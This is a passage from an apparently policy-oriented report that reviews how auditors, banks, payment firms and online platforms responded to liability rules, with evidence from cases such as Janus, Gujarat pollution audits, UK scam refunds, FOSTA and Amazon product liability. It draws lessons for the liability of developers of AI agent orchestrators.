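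Part of the decline came from a change in the law. In *Janus* (2011) the Supreme Court ruled that only someone with "ultimate authority" over a false statement could be liable for making it under Rule 10b-5. Until then, federal courts in the western states, and later in some southeastern ones, had let shareholders sue an auditor that took a substantial part in preparing a client's false accounts. Suggesting how to account for a transaction or finding and correcting errors could count as taking part. Auditors therefore had a reason to avoid correcting errors, just as an orchestrator's developer has a reason to avoid supervising a subagent closely if doing so strengthens the case for making the developer liable. After *Janus*, judges in those regions became more likely to dismiss such claims, relative to judges elsewhere, and auditors' settlements shrank. That comparison is based on only about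 50 lawsuits, however.

If liability had been improving audits, they should have worsened as it declined, but the evidence is mixed. The number of severe restatements fell from 124 in 2006 to 43 in 2013, which suggests improvement. But government-backed inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in an average of 22% of the audits inspected from 2005 to 2010, and in about 28% of those inspected from 2011 to mid-2016. The inspectors did not choose audits at random, so Honigsberg and colleagues draw no conclusion from the increase.

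After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect and discipline auditors. Official scrutiny was therefore growing while shareholders' lawsuits were becoming less of a threat. Honigsberg and colleagues do not claim that auditors' liability fell overall, because they did not measure penalties from regulators or most claims under state law.

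### Dropping risky clients

Auditors have also responded to liability by dropping clients. *Auditor resignations* (Shu, 2000) found that auditors were more likely to resign when a client's legal risk had increased or when the client no longer suited the kind of business they wanted. The greater the increase in legal risk, the more likely the client was to end up with a small auditor.

The largest firms' client lists changed in the same direction, according to *The Riskiness of Large Audit Firm Client Portfolios* (2004), which covers 1975 to 1999. The financial risk of their clients fell somewhat from 1985 to 1989, as worries about lawsuits grew, and fell clearly from 1990 to 1994, while the profession was lobbying for protection. It rose clearly from 1995 to 1999, after the profession had gained that protection. However, the large firms' share of the riskiest companies grew more slowly than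 their share of the whole market, so they were not seeking out the worst clients.

Together with the study of bankruptcies, this suggests that after liability was reduced in 1995, the biggest firms accepted riskier clients and became less likely to warn about the ones that failed. Liability had apparently encouraged them both to issue warnings and to turn away risky clients.

It is harder to say how much of the exclusion was defensive. Accounting firms have argued that fear of lawsuits makes them abandon clients that deserve an auditor. *Auditor Resignations, Litigation Risk and Litigation Experience* (Scholz, 2003) examined this claim using computer companies from 1988 to 1995 and found a link between legal risk and resignations. But Scholz points out that some signs of legal risk also indicate an unprofitable client, which an auditor might drop anyway. She also found that resignations looked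 much like dismissals, so some auditors may have arranged for the client to dismiss them. Counting only resignations would then understate how many clients auditors dropped.

Some resignations were responses to bad conduct. *Evidence on the association between financial restatements and auditor resignations* finds that a restatement made the auditor much more likely to resign, especially if it involved fraud or turned a reported profit into a loss. Companies with more severe restatements were also more likely to hire a smaller auditor afterward. A careful gatekeeper should leave a client that has lied about its profits. Resigning also alerts others, since Shu found that investors reacted by selling the company's shares, and that the size of the price drop varied with the risk of litigation.

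But a public company must have an auditor, so a client that loses one has to find another. If it moves from a large firm to a small one, its new auditor has less money to pay damages and therefore less to lose if it is sued. Liability may therefore send the riskiest companies to the auditors it affects least.

The collapse of Andersen doesn't seem to have made auditors much more willing to issue warnings about distressed clients. *The Effect of Sarbanes Oxley* notes that audit firms claimed to have become much more cautious about which clients they accepted and kept. But its preliminary results show no significant difference in how often auditors qualified their opinions on distressed companies before and after the act. An auditor that has already dropped its worst clients may have fewer warnings to give, so the unchanged rate is weak evidence about how carefully auditors were working.

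### An experiment with pollution auditors in India

Changing who pays the auditor can improve audits without increasing liability. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution three times a year and report it to the regulator.

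The regulator could already strike off an auditor that filed false reports, and no audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions and lasted two years. About half the plants carried on as before. For the others, Duflo and colleagues made several changes at once:

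- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of about $900 per audit, which covered the cost of doing the work.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without notice.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned about $700.

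Toward the end of the experiment, engineers also took repeat measurements at a sample of the plants that had carried on as before. Auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors put 73% of plants just below the limit, while the engineers found 19% there. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

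The changes cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants in the new one, so better auditors joining the program can't explain the improvement. Some false reporting continued. Auditors in the new system still put 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the engineers' measurements.

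Pollution fell as well. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. A few extremely high readings at plants in the old system increase this estimate, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap them. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. When pollution was more than ten times the limit, the regulator in most cases threatened to close the plant or had its utilities cut off, but it rarely did so when a plant was only slightly over.

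The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all the changes. Duflo and colleagues suspect that the parts depended on one another. Auditors might have taken higher pay without reporting more accurately if nobody had repeated their measurements, and plants that could still choose their auditors would have continued to favor lenient ones. Some separate evidence supports accuracy pay, because the pollution that auditors reported rose sharply when this pay began in the second year. But the researchers did not randomize its timing, so something else could have caused the increase.

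Under the old system, an auditor could lose its license for a false report, but this severe penalty achieved little because there was no routine way to find out that a report was false. Repeat measurements made the threat more believable without making the penalty harsher. By a rough estimate, the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced about $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution. Duflo and colleagues warn that this estimate omits some of the costs of reducing pollution, and that over a longer period the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors.

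### When the monitor pays the agent it checks

An orchestrator developer doesn't have the conflict of interest that an auditor has when its clients pay it. When the developer's software gives an outside invoice checker a job, the orchestrator's side pays the checker. The checker can't threaten to take its fees elsewhere if the developer finds fault with its work, and it can't choose who examines it. The developer can already assign the jobs, repeat a random sample of the checks and pay more for accurate ones, which is much of what Duflo and colleagues had to arrange in Gujarat. If liability affected auditors despite their conflict of interest, it could well have a stronger effect on a company without one.

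The conflict returns if subagent vendors pay for access to the orchestrator, as in the markets described by Hamdani and by Hua and Spier. It also returns if developers ask vendors to supply a certificate from an outside tester, because the vendor would choose and pay the tester. Eckstein and Shapira find that regulators and courts often give companies credit for relying on outside compliance advisers, even though the advisers are rarely sued when things go wrong. An orchestrator developer could similarly get credit for relying on certificates without making the furniture maker's suppliers any safer.

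Even a developer without this conflict has little reason of its own to look for leaks that hurt only the suppliers. Honest measurements reduced pollution in Gujarat because they went to a regulator that punished the worst plants. An orchestrator developer would keep its test results inside the company unless a law or contract required it to share them.

Of the auditors' responses, dropping risky clients may carry over most directly to orchestrators. A vendor that large orchestrators refuse can look for work from smaller ones, just as companies with severe restatements turned to smaller auditors. If those smaller orchestrators have few assets, the vendor's careless agent will be working under the developers that liability deters least.

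## What did banks and payment processors do when they were made to bear losses?

Investors can sue an auditor for a huge sum years after it approved a set of accounts. Banks and payment firms are often liable for much less, such as the refund of a single fraudulent payment. But they also face open-ended penalties when customers use their accounts for crime. They responded very differently to these two kinds of liability.

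### Chip cards in the United States

Until 2015, the bank that issued an American's payment card usually bore the loss when a criminal copied the card and used it in a shop. On October 1, 2015, the card networks moved that loss to the shop if the card had a chip and the shop had no terminal to read it. If both the bank and the shop had adopted chip technology, or neither had, the bank still paid. No statute required this change, which the networks made through the rules that banks and shops accept in order to take cards.

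The rule was easy to apply because anyone can tell whether a terminal reads chips. Chips were also a good precaution because each one produces a new code for every payment and is almost impossible to copy. Fumiko Hayashi's February 2025 briefing for the Kansas City Fed shows that chip payments grew from less than 5% of in-person credit card transactions in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022.

Some of the fraud moved to remote payments. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) reports that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud, most of it online, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Fraud also rose as a share of remote spending, so the growth of online shopping can't alone explain the increase.

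Later results were mixed even for fraud with copied cards, which the rule was meant to stop. On debit networks that traditionally ask for a PIN, losses from copied cards fell from 3.2 cents per $100 spent in person in 2015 to 1.7 cents in 2021. On networks that traditionally relied on signatures, such as Visa and Mastercard, they fell from 9.0 cents to 6.6 cents in 2017 but rose to 9.1 cents by 2021. In France and Australia, these losses were about 0.1 cents.

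Hayashi suggests that part of the reason is that criminals copy a card's magnetic stripe onto a new card and deliberately damage the new card's chip, so that the terminal reads the stripe instead. The issuing bank generally bears the loss in such cases, so a shop with a chip terminal has little financial reason to refuse the card. Chips also don't stop a thief from using a stolen card if nobody asks for a PIN. Losses from lost and stolen cards on the signature networks rose from 1.6 to 4.5 cents per $100 between 2015 and 2021.

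So the rule produced the precaution it specified and little else. A similar rule for orchestrators might make the developer pay unless its software checked the signature on a subagent's card. Developers would probably start checking signatures, but would have no new reason to test the subagents' work.

### Refunds for tricked payments in Britain

British payment firms have broader liability. In an authorized push payment scam, a criminal tricks someone into sending money from their own account, perhaps with a forged invoice. Since October 2024 the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) has required payment firms to refund most victims, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's firm pays the refund, normally within five business days, and the firm that received the money covers half. The rule protects individuals, charities and very small businesses. It doesn't specify any precautions, so firms can choose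 those that reduce their losses.

Many large banks already gave refunds under a voluntary code. In 2023 its members refunded 68% of their customers' losses, while most other firms refunded 17%. The firms that received the stolen money had generally paid nothing toward refunds. Once they had to bear losses, they had a reason to look for "mule" accounts, which criminals use to collect and move stolen money.

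Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned, found that losses in the first year were about 21% lower than in April to December 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The rule covered every firm at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison, so Frontier Economics looked at which firms improved most. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their total payments cut that rate by between 52% and 94%. Among the five that had received the least, the largest reduction was 23%, and some firms had no reduction at all.

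Liability theory predicts that pattern, but firms with unusually bad figures in one period often improve in the next even without such a rule. The interviews are more persuasive. One firm outside the voluntary code said its new exposure to losses had prompted a review led by its chief executive. It then built new detection models, began holding risky payments and monitored incoming money more closely. It called the rule "the main driver behind the investment." Most members of the code, which had been paying refunds for years, said the rule had sped up existing plans.

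UK Finance (2026), the banking industry's trade association, disputes that fraud fell, citing its own figures, which show a 19% rise in 2025. UK Finance counts a scam when the firm closes the claim, whereas Frontier Economics counts it when the money leaves the account. Victims of investment scams can take 18 months to realize what has happened, so many claims closed in 2025 concern payments made before the rule existed. To compare periods fairly, Frontier Economics counted only losses that victims reported within six months, so it can't show whether scams that take longer to report have declined.

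Some of the fraud also seems to have moved to foreign accounts, which the rule doesn't cover. Losses on payments to those accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Firms spent an estimated extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, leaving a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If slower scams fell at the same rate as the others, the benefit grows by £18 million. But if the rule also caused the whole £39 million increase in foreign losses, the result lies between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks the policy was worthwhile, because fraud would probably have grown without it.

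The share of all losses refunded to victims rose from 54% to 65%. The PSR (2026) reports 88% for the 18 months to March 2026, but that figure excludes claims that firms judged to be outside the rule. Total refunds did not rise, because total losses fell.

### Delayed payments and refused accounts

British firms' extra checks also affected honest customers. One firm told Frontier Economics that it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before." Another had limited how much customers could send abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges. Delays particularly worried business customers, since a frozen payment can leave staff unpaid. Firms handled most refund claims quickly, closing 78% within five business days and 97% within 35.

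Firms also froze or closed accounts they suspected of receiving stolen money, and became stricter about whom they accepted. Frontier Economics concludes that the risk of honest people losing their accounts is limited, partly because several large firms said their existing controls were already adequate. The evidence for this is weak, because firms did not supply comparable figures on how many legitimate payments they had held, and large firms' statements are little evidence about customers whom smaller firms turned away. The evidence is clearer that the rule did not drive payment firms out of business in its first year. For most firms with available figures, the cost of refunds fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, although for one it rose by 2.6%.

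Liability limited to a known sum therefore produced real monitoring, but also some exclusion, the extent of which has not been measured. It also put all the pressure on payment firms, although 69% of these scams, by number, begin on online platforms, which owe nothing under the rule.

### Money laundering and the Mexican border

US banks must check who their customers are, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones to the government. Regulators can penalize banks with inadequate controls. In 2012 HSBC had to pay more than $1.9 billion for breaking money-laundering and sanctions rules. Formally, banks are liable for their own failures, not strictly liable for their customers' crimes, but they have complained that they can't tell how much checking regulators will consider enough.

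*Bank Secrecy Act* (2018) examined how this affected customers near the Mexican border, where many businesses handle large amounts of cash. For the report, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, surveyed 406 banks, including all 115 that operated in the border region, about the years 2014 to 2016. The weighted response rate was 46.5%.

An estimated 80% of border banks had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk. Many of these closures may have been justified. Banks most often closed an account because they had reported suspicious activity on it, but they also closed accounts when customers had not answered their questions. Dropping such customers can be part of effective monitoring.

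But some banks told the GAO that they had filed suspicious activity reports to avoid criticism from examiners, not because they suspected anything, so a report is weaker evidence than it seems. Three of the 19 border banks the GAO interviewed generally closed an account automatically after a set number of reports, between one and four. An honest customer could therefore lose an account because of reports the bank filed to protect itself.

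Banks turned away whole categories of customer regardless of each customer's record, which is the clearest sign of defensive exclusion. An estimated 80% of border banks had limited or refused accounts for some high-risk types of business because those businesses drew closer attention from regulators. One bank stopped serving businesses that transfer or exchange money, saying they brought high risk and little reward. Another stayed out of a promising border town because the penalty for a mistake there could have closed the bank.

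The share of banks closing accounts is a poor measure of how many customers were affected. Two very large banks made most of the closures that banks counted for the GAO in 2016, and these were less than half a percent of the two banks' accounts. The effect was more visible in a few towns, such as Calexico, California, which lost five of its six bank branches between 2013 and 2016. The GAO's statistical analysis linked branch closures to money-laundering risk and to the kinds of places where people use mobile banking, but it could not isolate the effect of regulation.

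Excluding customers can also make crime harder to detect. The GAO told Congress that channels outside the banking system are generally less transparent and more vulnerable to money laundering. A business that loses its account may continue to operate in cash, and no bank monitors those transactions.

### Operation Choke Point

In 2013 the US Department of Justice began Operation Choke Point, which tried to stop fraudulent merchants by pursuing the banks and payment processors that moved their money. The department issued more than 50 subpoenas. In January 2014 Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle claims that it had ignored signs of fraud by a payment processor's clients, many of them payday lenders.

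Lawful businesses complained that they were losing their accounts too. Much of their anger was about a list that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, had published earlier, separately from the Justice Department's legal claims. It named merchant types the regulator associated with high-risk activity, and put Ponzi schemes alongside lawful trades such as payday lending and gun sales. A bank owed no damages for serving a gun shop, but the list gave it reason to expect awkward questions from its examiners. The regulator withdrew the list in 2014, and the Justice Department ended the operation in 2017.

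Banks rarely explain why they close an account, so it is hard to tell how many lawful merchants lost theirs because of the operation. The episode shows that banks can exclude businesses even when no court has found that serving them is wrong. In August 2025 President Trump ordered bank regulators to stop using "reputation risk" as a ground for supervision, partly in response to complaints about such exclusions.

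### Adult games on Steam and itch.io

Something similar happened to video games in July 2025, with even less legal pressure. Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, publicly urged payment companies to stop serving Steam and itch.io, two online game stores, because they sold games depicting rape and incest. Valve, which runs Steam, then banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks, and removed some games. Itch.io hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them.

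No new statute or court judgment prompted the removals. Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions on the stores, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve replied that Mastercard had not contacted it directly, but that payment processors had cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that are illegal or could damage Mastercard's brand. Legal liability may have played a part, because some adult content is illegal and in 2022 a California court had allowed a lawsuit against Visa over child abuse videos to proceed. But the immediate pressure came from campaigners, and companies passed it on through their contracts with each other.

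Those contracts encouraged stores to exclude lawful games, because nobody could say in advance which ones would damage a card network's brand, and a store that guessed wrong could lose the ability to take payments at all. Itch.io soon made its free adult games searchable again. Their content was no different from that of the paid games, but they involved no payments, which suggests that the store was mainly worried about losing access to processors.

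### Finding the banks behind counterfeit goods

Payment firms can also act precisely when someone shows them which customer to drop. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) studied online sellers of counterfeit drugs and software, which found their customers mostly through spam and similar advertising. Over about two years, they placed hundreds of test orders with 40 groups of sellers and used the payment records to identify the bank that handled each sale. Apart from a few banks that appeared only briefly, the 40 groups used just 25 banks between them.

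Brand owners used the same method to enforce their rights. A software company would buy a counterfeit copy and send the evidence to the card network, which traced the seller's bank and told it to act. A bank that did nothing faced rising fines and could eventually lose the right to open accounts for merchants.

Losing a bank hurts these sellers much more than losing a website. A seller can replace a blocked web address within minutes for a few dollars, but finding a new bank can take weeks. Banks that accept risky merchants also commonly hold back about 10% of each merchant's revenue for three to six months, and the merchant may forfeit that money if its account closes.

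In late 2011 a large software company began a systematic campaign of complaints, which McCoy and colleagues say led to the "decimation" of credit card sales of counterfeit software. Less careful campaigns against drug sellers had weaker effects, though some sellers closed and others turned to riskier ways of taking payment. The failure of a Latvian bank also disrupted the software sellers at about the same time, and sellers may have refused some orders only because they had learned to spot the researchers. Still, the complaints apparently did serious damage without requiring banks to drop all software sellers.

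That success did not extend to every market. McCoy told WUSF (2016) that 97% of the counterfeit luxury goods he had traced led to three large Chinese banks. Those banks closed accounts after complaints, but the sellers reappeared, often with the same web address and the same bank. Visa's fines started at $5,000 and reached $200,000 for repeat offenders, which is little to a major bank, and Visa had reasons not to push such valuable partners too hard. The IACC, the brand owners' trade group, reports that its *RogueBlock* program has closed more than 5,000 merchant accounts, but that total counts an account again if it reopens under another name and is closed again.

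### Why some rules led to monitoring

The cases differ in how much a firm could lose and in who discovered the wrong.

| Case | What a firm could lose | Who found the wrong | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip-card rule | The value of the disputed payment | The cardholder or issuing bank | Shops installed chip terminals |
| British refund rule | Up to £42,500 per claim, after the firms split the cost | The victim | More monitoring, with some frozen payments and closed accounts |
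| US money-laundering rules | Penalties large enough to threaten the bank | Often the bank itself | Reports, closed accounts and refusal of whole types of business |
| Complaints about counterfeits | Fines, then the right to serve merchants | The brand owner, by test purchase | Banks closed the accounts named in complaints |

If the possible penalty is large enough, a bank does better to close an account even when it is almost certainly harmless. Suppose an account earns a bank $5,000 a year and carries a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $1.9 billion penalty. The expected penalty is $19,000, which is more than the account earns, so the bank closes it. If the most the bank could lose were $50,000, it would keep the account unless the chance of a loss exceeded 10%. The section on exclusion describes this problem, in which a company bears the full harm but receives only part of the value.

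Predictability matters because a firm can compare the cost of monitoring with a loss it can estimate. British firms could forecast their refunds from past claims, and at least one used such a forecast to plan its spending. A border bank could not make such a forecast because its exposure depended on how an examiner would later judge its controls, so even when it did more checks, it could not know whether it had done enough.

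The third difference is whether anyone reports the wrongdoing. A scam victim wants a refund, so they tell the bank what happened. Money laundering has no victim who will complain to the bank, so the bank judges customers by their type. The counterfeit cases suggest how much a specific report helps, since banks that received one could close a single account.

These differences mostly occurred together, so we can't tell from these cases which mattered most. The British rule had limited losses, predictable claims and victims who came forward, while the money-laundering rules had none of these. We therefore can't conclude that capping an orchestrator developer's liability would be enough to make it monitor. A cap might work for the forged invoice, but it would do less for the leak, which is harder to trace.

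### Who pays when an AI agent makes the payment?

Card rules normally divide fraud losses between the bank that issued the card and the shop that accepted it. The shop is generally liable for remote purchases, as Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas note, but the loss usually passes to the issuing bank if that bank has separately confirmed the buyer's identity. An AI agent's online purchase is a remote purchase. The orchestrator's developer is usually neither the bank nor the shop, so under these rules it pays only if a contract passes the loss on to it.

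US law limits consumers' losses from unauthorized debit payments, for example to $50 if they promptly report a lost or stolen card. But a person who asks an agent to shop and dislikes what it buys may have authorized the payment. Under the federal regulation, if a customer gives someone else the means to pay, that person's payments generally count as authorized until the customer tells the bank otherwise. The regulation was written for human helpers, and it is unclear how it applies to software. The regulation also doesn't protect business accounts, so it would not help the furniture maker.

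New protocols for agent payments mainly supply better evidence. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, a user signs a digital "mandate" that records what the agent may do. The mandate covers the exact goods and price if the user is present, or sets conditions such as a maximum price if the agent will act later on its own. A further record can show the bank and the card network that an agent was involved. In a dispute, these records help establish whether the agent stayed within its instructions, but the networks' rules and the parties' contracts still determine who bears the loss.

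The card networks have also begun to identify agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, gives registered agents special payment credentials. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, lets a shop verify that Visa recognizes a visiting agent. Identifying agents could make wrongdoing easier to trace. It also gives the networks a way to exclude unfamiliar agents, as banks excluded unfamiliar businesses.

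Other systems leave the loss with either the sender or the recipient of the payment. When OpenAI and the payment company Stripe introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, the shop remained the official seller and was responsible for refunds and disputed charges. Blockchain payments usually can't be reversed, so the sender bears the loss unless the recipient returns the money.

A signed mandate could even weaken the furniture maker's position. Suppose the company had authorized its orchestrator to pay any invoice under $50,000 that the checker approved. The forged $40,000 invoice meets those conditions, so the record would show an authorized payment, with no sign that a subagent had been careless unless the agents had also recorded the check.

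If the furniture maker were a very small British business paying by bank transfer, it might instead claim a refund under the PSR's rule. The two payment firms would then share the loss, if the rule applies when a criminal deceives a customer's software rather than the customer. The firms could hold a suspicious transfer, but they would not have the purchase order that the orchestrator could have checked. The orchestrator's developer would owe nothing under that rule.

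## What did online platforms do when they were made liable, or shielded, for what others did?

US law treats online platforms even less consistently than it treats payment firms. A platform is hardly ever liable for what its users post, but it can be liable for their copyright infringement if it ignores complaints. Courts disagree about whether it is liable for dangerous goods that other companies sell through it. Several of these rules changed abruptly, so we can see how platforms responded.

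### The service that moderated its users

Prodigy was an early online service with at least two million subscribers. By 1995, they were posting about 60,000 messages a day on its bulletin boards. An anonymous user of its finance board accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont and its president of fraud, and the firm sued Prodigy for defamation.

In 1991 a federal court had found a rival service, CompuServe, not liable in a similar case. It compared CompuServe to a library, which has little control over the content of its books. Prodigy, however, advertised itself as a family-oriented service. Its software scanned every message for offensive language, and it recruited "Board Leaders" who could delete messages that broke its guidelines. The Supreme Court of New York, in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), held that these efforts made Prodigy a publisher, like a newspaper. Prodigy's "conscious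 choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control" had exposed it to more liability than services that did not moderate their boards.

Prodigy's agreement with the Board Leaders stated that they were not its agents and were solely responsible for their own actions. The court disregarded this wording because Prodigy required the leaders to enforce its guidelines and gave them a 28-page manual. A similar clause might also fail to protect an orchestrator developer that closely directs an outside subagent's work.

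The court considered the objection that its ruling would make other services stop moderating. It answered that customers who wanted a cleaner service would pay enough to cover the extra legal risk. That may be true of bad language, which subscribers see and dislike, but it is less likely for defamation, because the person defamed may not be a subscriber.

In Arlen and Kraakman's theory, monitoring can increase a company's liability because it produces evidence. Prodigy's moderation increased its liability more directly, since it was the legal ground for treating Prodigy as a publisher. Early copyright cases followed a similar pattern. Spier and Van Loo describe a bulletin board that was liable for copied *Playboy* photographs partly because its employees screened and organized users' uploads. A court was more lenient with an internet provider that did no screening.

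Nobody knows how many services would have stopped moderating, because the ruling had little time to affect them. Stratton Oakmont soon dropped its suit as part of a settlement, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press in *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements*. Congress overrode the decision less than nine months after the court made it. The case is good evidence that a liability rule can penalize monitoring, but we can't learn much from it about how companies respond to such a rule.

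### Moderation without liability

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what someone else posts. It also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. The official report on the bill, reproduced in Goldman's *47 USC 230's Legislative History*, lists overruling *Stratton Oakmont* as one of the bill's specific purposes. The statute's stated aims include removing "disincentives" to develop and use blocking and filtering technology.

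Section 230 removed the penalty for moderating but did not add one for failing to moderate. A platform that ignores complaints generally gets the same protection as one that investigates them. Platforms have therefore moderated mostly where it suits their business. Facebook disables more than a billion accounts a year, largely by automated means, and fake accounts annoy the users and advertisers it depends on. Twitter cut its moderation heavily after Elon Musk bought it in 2022.

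The results were worse for people who were not the platform's customers. Spier and Van Loo discuss GirlsDoPorn, a studio that tricked young women into making pornographic videos by promising that nobody would sell them online or in the United States. The studio then posted the videos on Pornhub, where its channel drew more than 600 million views. Many of the women told Pornhub about the deception and asked it to take the videos down, but Pornhub left them up. It began asking which videos to remove only after it learned of litigation against the studio.

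Twenty-two of the women won $12.8 million from the studio, which had moved money abroad and declared bankruptcy. Their position was much like that of the suppliers in the invoice example. The studio could not pay, and Pornhub, which could have limited the damage, earned money from the traffic and owed them nothing. Pornhub did not need to monitor anything to discover the problem, because the victims had reported it.

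### Copyright complaints

Section 230 does not cover copyright. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a platform is protected from liability for users' infringing uploads if it does not know about them and quickly removes them once the copyright owner complains. A platform loses this protection if it deliberately avoids learning about infringement, because courts treat willful blindness as knowledge. But it does not have to search for infringement, so it keeps its protection whether or not it moderates.

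A platform that receives a complaint has a strong reason to comply. If it keeps an infringing film online, it may face damages of up to $150,000 for willful infringement of a single work, but if it removes a lawful video, it loses only a tiny amount of traffic. The uploader can ask for the video back, but has to be willing to risk a lawsuit.

For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield interviewed platforms and copyright owners and examined a random sample of about 1,800 takedown requests from more than 108 million in a public archive, most of them sent to Google Search. In 4.2% of the requests, the material plainly did not match the work that the sender claimed to own. If that rate held for the whole archive, about 4.5 million requests had this error. Another 28.4% were doubtful for other reasons, for example because the use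 might have been legally permitted or the request did not properly identify the material.

These error rates are for complaints, not removals, since a platform may reject a bad complaint. A complaint that raises doubts can also still be valid. But the study found that many platforms removed material even when they were unsure about a complaint, because they feared losing their protection. Senders had little reason to be careful either, since US law penalizes only those who knowingly misrepresent that something infringes.

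The largest platforms have gone further than the law requires. YouTube's Content ID system compares uploads with files that copyright owners have supplied, and lets the owner block a matching video or collect its advertising revenue. Spier and Van Loo report that YouTube processed more than 1.5 billion copyright actions in 2022, more than 99% of them automated. YouTube's figures for the first half of 2021 show that uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of Content ID claims but won about 60% of those disputes. The low dispute rate could mean that nearly all the claims were right, or that most people did not bother to object. People are more likely to dispute a claim when they have a good case, so the 60% is not the error rate for all claims.

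The European Union now collects far more data on removals. Its Digital Services Act requires platforms to give a reason each time they remove or restrict content, and all but the smallest must send those reasons to a public database. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci counted 353 million entries from eight large social media platforms in the database's first 100 days. Platforms attributed almost all their decisions to breaches of their own terms rather than to illegality. But a platform worried about liability can write terms that ban anything risky, so it is hard to tell how much they removed because of the law. The entries also don't show which removals were mistakes.

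The EU law deals with the *Stratton Oakmont* problem explicitly. A platform loses its protection if it knows about illegal content and leaves it up, but not merely for searching in good faith. A liability rule for orchestrators could include a similar clause, so that developers are not worse off for auditing their subagents. The clause would not protect a developer that found a leak and ignored it.

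### The law on sex-trafficking content

In 2018 Congress passed the Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), which made an exception to Section 230 and exposed platforms to more claims over sex trafficking. The act also made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution.

Craigslist closed its US personal ads within days of the Senate's vote, before the bill became law. The section carried lawful dating ads as well as ads for sex, but Craigslist said it could not take the risk without endangering all its other services. Personal ads were free, so Craigslist gave up very little by closing them, just as Yale gave up very little by blocking Napster. Other sites also removed lawful sexual material.

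Federal agents seized Backpage, the best-known site for sex ads, five days before the president signed FOSTA, and prosecutors charged its operators under older laws. Its closure is therefore not evidence that the new liability worked.

A 2021 GAO report found that the Justice Department had charged the new crime in only one case by March of that year, partly because prosecutors had succeeded with other charges, such as money laundering. One person had sought civil damages under the same provision, and the court dismissed the case. The GAO also found that after the 2018 closures the market for sex ads had split among more sites, some based abroad, which made it harder for investigators to gather evidence.

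FOSTA had an effect despite the lack of prosecutions, since Craigslist closed its personal ads before anyone could prosecute it. The lack of prosecutions suggests that the law mostly led platforms to exclude content rather than monitor it. A platform that wanted to keep its personal ads and monitor them could not be sure that its monitoring would satisfy a court, and the ads were not worth the risk.

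FOSTA's effect on people's safety is disputed. Supporters expected the law to make it harder for traffickers to sell their victims. Spier and Van Loo cite work by Danielle Citron and Quinta Jurecic, who conclude that FOSTA has not been an effective tool against trafficking, and by Kendra Albert and colleagues, who argue that it made sex work more dangerous. Sex workers had used online ads to screen clients, and some moved to the street when the sites closed. In a 2020 survey by Hacking//Hustling, a group of sex workers and their allies, about a third of the 98 people who answered online reported more violence from clients after the law passed. The survey had no comparison group, reached people through activist networks, and could not separate FOSTA's effects from those of the Backpage seizure.

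### Dangerous goods on Amazon

Albert Stokes died in 2014 when a motorcycle helmet he had bought from a third-party seller on Amazon came off in a crash. Martin (2021), in *A Gatekeeper Approach to Product Liability for Amazon*, reports that a court ordered the helmet's manufacturer to pay his family $1.9 million, but the manufacturer had not paid by August 2018. Amazon settled with the family for $5,000.

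A traditional shop is usually strictly liable for the defective goods it sells. Amazon has mostly avoided this liability by arguing that it is not the seller, because it never owns the goods that other companies sell on its site. Most courts have agreed, even in some cases where Amazon stored and delivered the product. Amazon also routinely moved these lawsuits to federal courts, which are reluctant to change state liability law.

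In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a replacement laptop battery that exploded and severely burned Angela Bolger. A Hong Kong company had sold the battery under another name, but Amazon had stored it, taken her payment and shipped it in Amazon packaging. The court reasoned that Amazon was well placed to monitor for harmful products, could adjust its fees to sellers to cover the risk, and might be the only company an injured customer could reach. The following year, the Texas Supreme Court rejected a claim against Amazon over a remote control whose battery had injured a one-year-old, because Amazon had not owned the remote control.

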